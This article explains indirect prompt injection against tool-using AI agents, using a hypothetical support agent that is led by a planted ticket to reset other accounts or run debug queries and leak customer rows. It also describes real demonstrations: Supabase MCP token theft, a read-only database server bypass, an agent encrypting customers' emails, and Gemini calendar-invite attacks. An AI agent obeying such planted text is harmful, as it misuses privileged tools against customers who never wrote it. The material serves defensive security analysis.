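# How text planted in an AI agent's data can trigger privileged tools: the password-reset and debug-query scenario

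## The support agent, its tools and the planted message

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker gives the model text worded so that it will follow the text as an instruction. If the model can only answer questions, the usual result is a bad answer. Many companies now connect models to tools that send email, change accounts and read databases, and a successful injection can make the model use those tools. Customer support is an obvious place for this to happen because strangers write most of the text in a support queue.

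In this scenario, an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle support tickets. The agent can look up an order, reply to a ticket, reset a customer's password, and run a debug query, which reads the customer database directly and is meant for engineers tracing faults. A ticket arrives about a late parcel, with a real order number and an ordinary complaint. Further down, it contains instructions to the model to reset the password on someone else's account, or to run a debug query and include the output in the reply, neither of which is needed to deal with a late parcel.

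The scenario is an illustration, not a record of one company's incident. Researchers have built test environments with most of the same parts. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for tool-using agents, includes a tool that sends password-reset links. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a support agent works through customer tickets alongside notes from collaborators, and planted notes contain instructions to dump credentials, delete logs or reset an API key (a password that one program uses with another). Handling a legitimate ticket requires much less access. *Agentao* (2026) gives a representative set of tools for sorting and answering tickets: fetch the customer's profile, search the help pages, draft a reply and send it.

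### How text becomes an action

A language model is a program that takes text and generates a continuation. All the instructions and data it is given must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The developer puts a system prompt at the top of that window, which contains standing instructions about the agent's job and a list of the tools it can use. The task comes next, such as "handle ticket 5512", followed by whatever the agent fetches while working on it.

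An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it can call tools, read their results and decide what to do next. The model cannot access a database by itself, so it generates a tool call, a structured request with a function name and arguments, such as `lookup_order(order_id="48213")`, and ordinary software executes it. In the loop that *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes, the software gives the model the whole context, and the model generates either a tool call or a final answer. If it generates a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and gives the updated context back to the model.

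For a genuine ticket, the loop runs only a few times. The ticket's text goes into the context. The model generates an order lookup, and the software returns a line showing that the parcel has been at a depot since Tuesday. The model then generates a reply call containing two polite sentences, and the software posts them to finish the job.

Once the ticket with the planted passage is in the context, the model processes the attacker's text alongside the system prompt and the staff member's task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes how the model in this general kind of agent may then carry out the attacker's goal instead of the user's request. If it does, the surrounding software receives a well-formed call to a real tool, and a password-reset request looks the same whether a locked-out customer or a thief prompted it.

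### Four tools and one set of credentials

| Tool | Does a late parcel need it? | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Yes | Other people's orders, if the tool accepts any order number |
| Ticket reply | Yes | A way to receive whatever the agent has read |
| Password reset | No | Someone else's account, if the call can name the destination address |
| Debug query | No | Any customer's data, once a reply carries it out |

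The agent can call the password reset and the debug query, but its current task needs neither, so they are unrelated tools. They are also privileged, because they change accounts or read data that the ticket's author has no right to change or read. A task can also need a privileged tool. For example, every parcel complaint needs an order lookup, and a lookup that accepts anybody's order number exposes other customers' data.

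A password-reset tool that always mails the link to the address on file lets an attacker do little more than annoy the account holder. The version in *TACT-Bench* is more dangerous because it takes the destination address as an argument and leaves the agent to check that it is a verified contact for the account. The documentation describes this design as realistic, since company systems often expose powerful operations and rely on the caller to follow procedure. A human clerk would have had that procedure as a written policy, but when the caller is a model, text in its context window can affect whether it makes the check.

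The rows returned by the debug query first enter the agent's context window, where the attacker cannot see them. The attacker therefore also needs a return path, which is a way to receive data that the agent has read. The reply tool provides one, because the attacker opened the ticket and will receive the answer. A company cannot remove this tool from a support agent whose job is to answer tickets.

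An agent that handles parcels can end up with a debug query partly because of how tools are connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data sources. Each connected system, such as the ticket queue or the database, has a server that publishes a list of its tools. According to *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026), mainstream implementations grant access once per session and write every tool from every connected server into the system prompt. The paper's worked example is an operations assistant that connects to five servers and so holds 47 tools, 21 of which the paper counts as high-risk, meaning that they can cause irreversible effects or let data out. In such a setup, if someone connects the database for the engineers' convenience, the agent also has the debug query available whenever it handles a parcel complaint.

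Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, call this surplus "excessive agency". Their example is an agent that has a simple calculation to do but could also send email or alter a database. They argue that the failure often lies more in which tools an agent may use than in the model's reasoning. This is a diagnosis rather than a measurement, but the company can act on it, because it controls which tools the agent can call even though it can't control what strangers write in tickets.

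A customer who logs in to the shop's website sees only her own orders, because the site checks each request against her login. The agent's tools, however, commonly run under a service account, a login that belongs to the software itself. Its permissions are often broader than any single customer's, since the next ticket could come from anyone. When the planted passage leads to a debug query, the database checks the service account's permissions and allows the query. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article from the security vendor Trend Micro, describes an agent that has posted the production database's authentication tokens in a public comment thread, using its own service account and approved tools, without setting off an alert. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority leads it to use that authority.

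### Direct and indirect injection

Suppose the company also runs a chatbot on its website, and a customer types into it the same words that the attacker put in the ticket. This is direct prompt injection, because the manipulation comes from the user who is conversing with the model.

In the ticket queue, the user is the staff member who told the agent to handle the ticket, not the attacker. The attacker's words arrive through a data channel, which is any route that brings the model content to process rather than instructions to follow. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in a data channel and the model follows them while doing someone else's task. *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists documents, web pages, tickets, logs, runbooks and tool outputs among the carriers. The same applies if the agent starts on each ticket automatically, because the task still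 comes from the company and the ticket is still data.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page is entitled to decide what it contains, but that does not include the right to redefine a reader's task. Tickets are a little more complicated because customers use them to make legitimate requests. The agent should look up a customer's parcel because she asked, and another customer may honestly ask for a password reset. So an agent cannot treat every request in a ticket as hostile, but the customer who wrote it has no say over other people's accounts or which internal tools the agent runs.

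The two forms differ most importantly in whose authority the attacker uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders, all of which the customer could also do on the website. If ordinary software ties each of those actions to the logged-in customer, a customer who gains complete control of the model can do little more than he could before. The paper warns that in a poor implementation he might be able to return another user's order.

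Limiting the agent to its user's rights gives much less protection in the ticket queue, where the user is a staff member who may reset any customer's password. The attacker would still have all of that staff member's rights. To get protection from such a limit, the company would have to specifically design the tools to work only for the customer whose ticket is open.

A user who manipulates a chatbot restricted to his own account mostly affects that account. The planted ticket harms other people, including the customer who loses an account, the customers whose rows go out in the reply, and perhaps the employee in whose name the agent acted. None of them wrote the planted text. Other office agents show the same pattern. *A2AS* (2025) describes an assistant that manages an employee's email and can query the company's customer records. An outsider sends a message telling it to extract the customer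 list and mail it to him. The assistant can do this because it has the employee's access, and the customers are harmed. In a scenario from Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, the attacker doesn't need to open a ticket. The planted text is already in a database field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. When a service representative asks for a summary of a purchase record, the text leads the model to send a phishing email disguised as an internal message.

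Some attacks are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. For example, an attacker can persuade a customer to paste the attacker's text into the chatbot. This is direct injection if classified by who enters the text, but it resembles indirect injection if classified by who is harmed. Ordinary cases are easier to classify, and it helps to do so before comparing results. The attacks in *TACT-Bench* come through the conversation, while the planted notes in *DUMA-Bench* come through a data channel. A model that resists a manipulative user may still follow a note in a file, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how the model would do on the other.

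### Where the terms come from

The term "prompt injection" is older than most of the agents it now applies to. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed it on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, for a trick that Riley Goodside had shown the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to translate a text that contained an instruction to drop the translation and output something else, and the model did so. Willison pointed out that developers built such services by joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string.

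He compared this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's input into a command and the database executes part of the input. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the values separately, so that a value cannot become a command. Willison hoped for a similar remedy for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. Rehberger (2024) drew the same contrast in *Trust No AI*, writing that developers can get precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but that none exists for prompt injection.

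Willison later credited the name to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022. The security company Preamble says in *5 Years of Defending AI* that it had reported the flaw to OpenAI ten days before that.

All of this concerned people typing prompts to a model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form, where the prompt comes from someone other than the user. They argued that an attacker with no access to the application can place text where the model is likely to retrieve it, and that processing this text is comparable to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion engines, and on applications they had built for the purpose. Some of their routes are passive, such as planting text on a web page that a search may retrieve.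 Others are active, such as emailing the text to an address where a model will process it. A support ticket is an active route, and a very easy one to use because the company invites people to submit tickets.

Greshake and colleagues also reported that injected text could control whether and how an application called other services. In this scenario, that kind of control takes the agent from a late parcel to a password reset. But they studied early systems, and they described some intrusions through automated systems with little oversight as a future possibility. Their demonstrations also don't establish how often such attacks succeed.

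For the support agent, we need evidence of how readily agents make such calls and how much of the risk an input filter removes. An input filter is any check that inspects, blocks or rewrites incoming text before the model acts on it. How readily agents make harmful calls depends on which calls an experiment tries to provoke. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios. The competition deliberately used harmful actions related to the agent's ongoing task and let attackers see the conversation before they wrote their text. Those conditions are closer to an order lookup on the wrong customer than to a debug query in the middle of a parcel complaint.

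## Analysis of the design: from a ticket to a privileged call

Anyone with the agent's code and settings can answer part of the question without an experiment, by following one ticket through the loop and noting what text the model has at each step and what the software does with the model's output. The example is the late-parcel ticket, number 5512, with a placeholder for the planted passage.

### One ticket through the loop

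| Step | What enters the model's context | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt and a description of each of the four tools | Loads the descriptions and sends them with every request to the model |
| 2 | The task: handle ticket 5512 | Passes on the staff member's instruction |
| 3 | "My parcel is late, order 48213. [PLANTED TEXT]" | Fetches the ticket and adds its text |
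| 4 | The model's own call, `lookup_order(order_id="48213")` | Runs the lookup under the service account |
| 5 | "At depot since Tuesday" | Adds the result |
| 6 | The model's own call, `debug_query([QUERY])` | Runs the query under the service account |
| 7 | Rows from the customer database | Adds the result |
| 8 | The model's own call, `reply_ticket(ticket_id="5512", text="[ROWS]")` | Posts the reply where the ticket's author can read it |

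In the password version of the attack, the model generates `reset_password(account="[VICTIM]", send_to="[ADDRESS]")` at step 6, and the attacker needs nothing from the agent after that.

The descriptions loaded at step 1 are short. *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem*, an article from the security company Quarkslab, prints the code of a small agent in which the model receives a tool's name, one sentence on its purpose and a list of its arguments. The model never receives the function that carries out the call, which is ordinary code. A developer who wants to limit access to the tool can therefore put the rule in the prompt, where the model considers it along with all the other text, or in the function, where it runs on every call.

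At step 3, the model's input contains both the company's text and the attacker's. The developer can put markers around the ticket or add a sentence telling the model to treat it only as data. But these safeguards are also text that no software enforces, and how the model responds to them depends on its training.

At step 6 the software finds that `debug_query` exists and that its arguments have the right form, so it runs the query. A tool call has no field that records which sentence led to it.

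Quarkslab built a working version of most of this path in FailMed AI, a fictional medical assistant running on the 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku. Its record-fetching function accepted any patient number the model supplied, without checking that it belonged to the logged-in patient. At first, asking for another patient's history was enough to get it. The testers then added a sentence to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. When they gave the assistant a web page with an instruction hidden in a comment, it fetched the other patient's record again. Finally, they restored the weaker prompt and added the check to the function, which refused the request.

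The article covers one home-made application and doesn't report how many attempts each result took, so it shows only that the attack is possible. In a ticket queue, the logged-in user is a clerk, so the same check would have to use the customer who opened ticket 5512, and the software would need a reliable way to identify that customer.

### What the attacker needs from each tool

The password reset is a write, so a single call changes something in the company's systems. But the attacker gets the account only if the reset link or code reaches a place he controls, such as an address he supplies in the call. Some companies might instead have a tool that returns a temporary password to the caller, so that a clerk can read it out over the phone. If the caller is an agent, the password enters its context window, and the agent can reveal it in a reply on the ticket.

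The debug query only reads data, so the attacker also needs a way to get the results out. In the trace, they leave in the reply at step 8, but there may be other routes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the possible routes as almost limitless, since any tool that can request a web address, load an image or offer a link to click can pass data to whoever runs the site at the other end. A company could have a clerk approve every reply and still leak data if the clerk's screen automatically loads images from addresses in the agent's draft.

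Restrictions that make each tool fairly safe alone can fail when one agent has both. One such restriction is to have the reset tool mail links only to the address on file. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes the mistake of connecting a tool meant for reading to a database under an identity that can also insert, update and delete. If the shop's debug query runs under such an identity, planted text could lead the agent to change the victim's address on file and then request the reset. The reset tool would then mail the link to the attacker while working as designed.

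The reset could also come before the query. A reset usually creates a one-time code, and if the shop stores that code in readable form, the agent can fetch it with the debug query and send it to the attacker in its reply. Willison gives a related example in which an attacker emails an AI assistant, telling it to forward its owner's password-reset emails to him and then delete them. On many websites the attacker can start the reset from the login page, so the agent only has to fetch and send the code.

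OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, warns that agents can chain tools in ways that get around the controls on each one. Its example is an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one interface and puts it in a response a user can see, which is close to what happens between steps 6 and 8. A company that reviews its tools one at a time could approve the query because engineers need it and the reply because customers need it, without considering what they do together.

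### Six conditions

For the attack to pay off, all of the following must hold.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The planted text reaches the model | The agent handles an ordinary parcel complaint |
| The model follows it | The text stays in the context and leads to no call |
| The tool is available | The model may still generate the call, but the software has nothing to run |
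| The credentials suffice | The database refuses, or returns only what the ticket's author may see |
| No independent check intervenes | A rule or a person stops the call before it runs |
| The attacker gains from the result | The link goes to the account holder, or the rows never leave the company |

The company needs to remove only one of these conditions, but it must remove it completely. That is difficult for the first two, because both depend on how the attacker words the ticket. An input filter addresses the first and training the model to ignore such text addresses the second, but either can succeed with one wording and fail with another. The tools and the credentials are settings, so an agent that has no debug query can't run one, however the attacker words the ticket.

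As an invented example, suppose a filter stops 95% of planted tickets and the model follows the text in 20% of those that get through. If the attack's other conditions are met, each ticket has a 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who sends *n* tickets succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for a hundred tickets. If the credentials don't permit the query, the chance is zero regardless of how many tickets the attacker sends.

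The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they wouldn't be. A filter that blocks one ticket will probably block near copies of it, and a sender with a hundred parcel complaints might attract attention. But a patient attacker changes the text after each failure, so later attempts may work better than the first. Willison makes a similar point about products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a figure he calls "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

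The reliability of an independent check depends on who or what carries it out. A rule in ordinary software gives the same answer each time, but a clerk who approves calls may be tired or may believe the agent's explanation of why the reset is necessary. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-leader of OWASP's work on agents, lists people's excessive trust in agents as a separate risk. In its example, a finance operator approves a fraudulent payment because the agent claims to have verified it.

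A company may remove a tool but leave another that can do the same job. OWASP's example is an agent that only needs to write a file but gets a tool for running system commands, which can write the file and do almost anything else. Deleting `reset_password` from the agent's tool list achieves little if the debug query can write to the accounts table.

The last condition concerns the attacker's profit, but a company can be harmed even if that condition isn't met. Someone who only wants to cause trouble could lock out a few hundred customers by triggering resets, if the tool disables the old password immediately.

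### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" is much older than language models. It comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short paper by the operating-system designer Norm Hardy. In it, he told what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who used the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX and had it record the statistics in a file there.

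The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist yet when the programmers wrote that part of the code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could reject the name of the billing file, but that wasn't the only sensitive file, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

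He traces the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". The user gave it permission to write to his files, and the licence gave it permission to write in SYSX. The licence was meant for writing statistics and the user's permission for writing debugging output. The compiler had no way to specify which permission to use for each write, so the operating system accepted either one for either purpose.

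Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, and the compiler would write to the file that the capability identified. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it just by knowing its name.

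The support agent corresponds to the compiler, its service account to the licence, and the customer database to the billing file. The attacker has no permission to read the database, just as Hardy's user had no permission to overwrite the bills, and in both cases the system that guards the data checks only the deputy's permission. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. Similarly, a support agent that was fairly safe can become dangerous when an engineer connects it to the database, even if nobody has changed the model or the prompt.

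The agent's differences from the compiler mostly make its position worse. Hardy's user could choose only the name of the output file, and the compiler's fixed code determined what to do with it. The ticket's author can affect which tools the model calls, with which arguments and in what order. Hardy's user also ran the compiler himself, so the operating system could at least identify him. Here the attacker only writes the ticket and a clerk runs the agent, so the clerk's authority is open to misuse as well as the agent's.

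That third party is a problem for some newer definitions. OWASP's guide to agent threats describes a confused deputy as an agent with higher privileges than its user, and gives the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into running database queries that he could not run himself. It recommends, among other things, checking whether the user who submitted the prompt has the right to the requested action. In the ticket queue that user is the clerk, who may well have the right, in which case the check passes and the attack succeeds. Hardy's version fits better because it is about which authority the deputy should use for a particular action. For an action requested in a ticket, that should be no more than the authority of the ticket's author.

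The agent could also be designed around capabilities. When ticket 5512 arrives, ordinary software could find the customer who sent it and give the agent a lookup tool tied to her orders, with no argument that could hold anyone else's number. Planted text could still lead the model to call the tool, but only to look up her own parcel. Researchers have tested several ways to restrict tools and check calls, which reduce the agent's usefulness to varying degrees.

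### The lethal trifecta

Willison's post of June 2025 gives a simpler test, which an ordinary user can apply without reading code. He warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data.

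The debug-query attack combines private data (the customer database), untrusted content (the ticket), and a way to send data outside the company (the reply). A demonstration on Supabase, a hosted database service, had the same three parts. Removing any one of them stops the attack. A support agent has to read and answer tickets, so the company can only restrict the private data, by limiting the agent's access to the records that the customer on the ticket may see.

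The password reset doesn't fit so well. If the attacker already knows the victim's account name, he needs only the reset tool and a ticket. The agent doesn't have to read anything private or send him any of the company's stored data. The third part could cover the mailed link, since a secret leaves the company in that email, but it doesn't cover other write operations, such as cancelling a stranger's order or deleting an account, where the harm is complete as soon as the call runs and no data has to leave.

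Willison's account is explicitly about stealing data, so a company can pass his test and still be exposed to other attacks. Suppose the shop removes the debug query and limits order lookups to the customer on the ticket, but keeps the reset tool, which accepts any address. The agent no longer has access to anyone else's private data, but an attacker can still take over an account with one planted ticket. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed data-theft attacks by closing the route by which data got out. That is a sensible fix for a leak, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from getting an order cancelled.

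For writes, a company also needs to check whether an agent that reads untrusted content can change something the content's author has no right to change. The late-parcel agent can, even with its reply tool switched off.

### OWASP's categories

OWASP sorts the same weaknesses into numbered categories, which security teams use to organise reviews. Its entry on excessive agency, LLM06 in the 2025 list for language-model applications, covers any design in which unexpected or manipulated model output can cause damage, whatever the reason for that output. An agent that runs a destructive query because the model made a mistake has the same flaw as one that runs it because of planted text.

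The entry lists three root causes, and the shop's agent has all of them. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools it does not need, such as the debug query. OWASP notes that this commonly happens when developers try out an extension, choose a better one and leave the first connected. Excessive permissions means a tool can do more in other systems than it should. In an OWASP example that closely matches the service account, a tool meant to serve one user connects with a privileged account that can open every user's files. Excessive autonomy means the agent takes high-impact actions without independent approval, as when it resets a password with no one confirming it.

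OWASP describes an assistant that summarises email and receives a hostile message telling it to search the inbox and forward what it finds. Any of three measures would prevent the theft: a tool that can only read mail, credentials that permit only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. None of these requires the assistant to recognise the hostile message. OWASP also recommends cleaning inputs as good coding practice, but it says that the systems that carry out an action should check whether it is allowed, and that developers shouldn't rely on the model for this. It classes logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage without preventing it.

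Tool misuse, or ASI02, is on the newer list for agents that OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce it with cases in which agents used legitimate tools destructively. In his slides, Sotiropoulos explains that attackers use ambiguous or injected content to affect which tool the agent picks or which arguments it supplies, and that the resulting calls can stay within policy and the agent's permissions. In his example, an agent has a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as cleaning up old items and summarising the result. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old. In response to one request, the agent deletes those records and then uses its permitted email tool to send the affected data outside.

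The categories of excessive agency and tool misuse overlap, but they are useful at different times. A reviewer can find excessive agency before any attack by comparing the agent's tools and permissions with its job. Tool misuse describes what happens when someone exploits those tools and permissions. It can happen even when the agent has only the tools it needs, for instance when planted text puts another customer's order number into a lookup that every parcel complaint requires.

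The planted ticket also falls under two neighbouring entries in the agent list. ASI01, goal hijack, covers an agent adopting the attacker's goal in place of its own task. ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents with more authority than they should have, and Sotiropoulos places the confused deputy there. A security team that classifies the attack under only one entry may fix only that part of it.

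### Possible and frequent

Analyzing the design can show that an attack is possible and which conditions it depends on. If the agent has no route to the database, planted text can't make it query the database, and establishing that requires no testing. But the trace goes from step 5 to step 6 only if the model generates the call, and the design doesn't show how likely that is. The probability could be one in two or one in ten thousand, and it probably changes with the model, the wording and the tool. The analysis also doesn't show how many attackers will try.

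OWASP's rankings don't fill this gap, because they don't count the agents that ran without trouble and so can't give a rate. The August 2026 edition moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, so its old label, "LLM06", is out of date. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that this is the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

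The same edition ranks prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attacks are rare, because companies keep quiet about them, or because nobody notices them, which is quite possible when every call in the log is valid.

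## Demonstrations on real products

Researchers have carried out the whole chain, from planted text to privileged call, on real software, usually in a copy they set up themselves. A successful demonstration shows that one configuration was exploitable with the model and settings used at the time. It doesn't show how common such configurations are, because the researcher chooses the set-up and can keep rewriting the planted text until something works. Several of these researchers also sell security products for agents, which gives them a reason to choose alarming examples. Responses from the tested products' vendors are a partial check on this, because those vendors have little reason to confirm a flaw that doesn't exist.

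### A support ticket and a private table

The closest match to the debug query is a mid-2025 demonstration by researchers at General Analysis. They gave Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, access to a Supabase database through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025) relays the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the assistant to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, filed by an attacker, contains instructions to read a private table, `integration_tokens`, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The assistant runs one query to read the table and another to write the message, and the attacker finds the tokens when he next opens the ticket.

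The support system was a simulation. According to the developer of Tansive, an open-source runtime for agents, it kept tickets and messages in two ordinary tables and API keys in the private one. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an article from a company that sells a gateway for MCP traffic, describes three roles with very different rights:

| Database role | Who uses it | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| `anon` | The customer, here the attacker, through the public support form | Create his own ticket and messages |
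| Support role | A human support worker | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| `service_role` | The developer's assistant, through the MCP server | Run any query on any table |

Row-level security, a database feature that controls which rows each role may read or change, limited the attacker to his own ticket. The support role had no rights to the tokens table, so a support worker who believed the planted message couldn't have followed its instructions. The message worked on the developer's assistant because `service_role` bypasses row-level security by design.

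Here a single database-query tool did what the shop's debug query and reply tool did separately. Willison points out that most lethal-trifecta attacks depend on a user connecting several MCP servers, while this one server supplied all three parts. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have blocked the write into the ticket. But even with that setting, the assistant could still have read the tokens, and another tool might have sent them out.

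An outsider's text can reach a developer who never looks at the support queue. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes a related demonstration by Zenity. Companies often connect their support inbox to Jira, a tracker that developers use, so that incoming emails automatically become tickets. Zenity wrote an error report containing instructions, disguised as technical detail, for Cursor to search the developer's code for a secret and send it to an outside website.

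### Supabase's reply

Supabase first responded in July 2025, when one of its engineers wrote on Hacker News that the company had added several measures a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged read-only use, and its server wrapped every query result in text discouraging the model from following instructions in the data. The engineer said the published attacks no longer worked, even on less capable models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, but called prompt injection "generally an unsolved problem". The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or responded to its messages.

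Rerunning the published attacks shows only that the warnings work against those exact wordings. A commenter in the same thread proposed instead that one model context read the tickets, another run the queries, and ordinary code between them enforce the rules. Cursor has a single context, so developers who use it can't separate the two jobs this way.

Supabase published its full reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), on 16 September. The company said there had been no reported cases of a customer suffering a data leak through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said remains fully enforced, but conceded that the server may run with higher privileges and did so in this case. General Analysis and Supabase are describing the same arrangement, in which row-level security still applies to every role it covers but doesn't cover the assistant's role. The absence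 of reported leaks is mildly reassuring, although a customer could easily miss one.

Supabase accepted the main finding. It wrote that anyone who connects an agent to a live production database without further safeguards risks a leak, and that this is true of any company's database because the problem lies in how language models use tools. Supabase already offered a read-only mode, a mode that limits queries to one project, and a setting that restricts which groups of tools the model can use. It considered prompt injection the number one concern even in read-only mode.

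The company had put warnings around query results and tested them on weaker models that were easier to fool. It had also experimented with classifiers, here meaning language models that flag dangerous content. It wrote that these approaches "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". The post gives no figures, but the admission deserves some weight because a vendor has little to gain from saying that its safeguards are incomplete.

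Supabase mainly advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data. It tells them to use a test copy or disguised data instead, approve each tool call by hand, limit the tools and log the queries. It expects people to tire of approving calls, and warns them to check that no part of a call is off screen. For developers who run the whole system, including the model, it suggests considering CaMeL, a design that separates untrusted data from the model that controls the tools.

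The planned changes included access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, a production mode that restricts riskier behaviour, and a server that reuses a customer's existing permissions and row policies. All of these limit what the assistant can do, whatever text it has read. They matter more to the online shop than the advice about test copies, because a support agent needs the real, current orders.

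Supabase offers only an impression of how common the dangerous configuration is. It believes that no security team would approve such a set-up, but that many people who build software by prompting an AI work alone, directly on production databases.

### A read-only server that could write

A read-only setting protects data only if the software enforcing it works. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, the sequel to Trend Micro's article about leaked authentication tokens, describes how the researchers bypassed such a setting. They simulated a software company whose support agent reads tickets from a Postgres database and writes its answers in a comments table that customers can see. The same database holds login tokens and API keys, which the agent's service account can read. The agent connects to the database through an MCP server that is supposed to allow only reads.

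That server began each request by starting a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses every change, and then passed on whatever query the model had supplied. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that a single query could contain several commands, so it could end the read-only transaction and then make changes.

TrendAI's planted ticket resembled an internal procedure. It led the agent to read the tokens table and then use the flaw to write the tokens into the comments, where the attacker could collect them. This took only two tool calls. An agent with a separate reply tool wouldn't have needed the flaw, since it could have put the tokens in an ordinary reply.

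The fix took a long time to reach users. The AI company Anthropic released the server as a reference implementation in November 2024, and a security researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog reported it independently in April 2025 and supplied a patch. In May, Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project, but the downloadable packages stayed unpatched. One of them still had about 21,000 downloads a week when Datadog published its findings in August. On 28 January 2026, TrendAI reported the flaw in the version on Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software. Docker confirmed it two days later and has since removed that version.

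Users had downloaded the Docker version more than 100,000 times, and Trend Micro infers that it ended up connected to agents in "countless production deployments". The download count alone doesn't support that, because it also includes tests, abandoned projects and repeat downloads. A working copy is open to this attack only if the agent reads strangers' text and its database account can reach something worth stealing.

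Trend Micro also argues that conventional defences miss such attacks. It is right that a web firewall finds no malicious code in a ticket, but less convincing in dismissing role-based permissions because they control tables and not rows. In its own test, the service account could read an entire table of login tokens, which an agent doesn't need for answering tickets. Without that access, the theft would have failed even with the flaw in place. Datadog recommends a restricted database account for this server, but notes that a caller could still disrupt other people's queries by changing settings on a shared connection.

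TrendAI then tested an attack that damaged data instead of stealing it, so the attacker needed no way to get data back. It set up OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with the sole job of assigning each new ticket a priority. The agent had permission to write to the database, and a scheduled task ran it unattended. A planted ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen, so customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. The agent then set the ticket's priority as usual.

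The researchers needed seven versions of the planted text, which they refined with help from ChatGPT. They reproduced the attack with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025 or earlier. TrendAI accepts that newer models may refuse particular wordings, but expects other wordings to work as long as an agent reads attackers' text and has tools that can access important data.

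In another of its tests, hidden text in a passport image led a document-processing agent to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's own record. The text didn't name any tools, and the agent worked out which ones to call. So an attacker who writes to the shop might not need to know that its agent has a tool named `debug_query`.

### Calendar invitations to a live assistant

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested the publicly available versions of Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts.

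Researchers planted text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The text had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. Gemini then fetched the invitation, which brought the planted text into its context. A central model in Gemini plans each task and passes parts of it to agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home, so a question about meetings could lead to a call to an unrelated tool.

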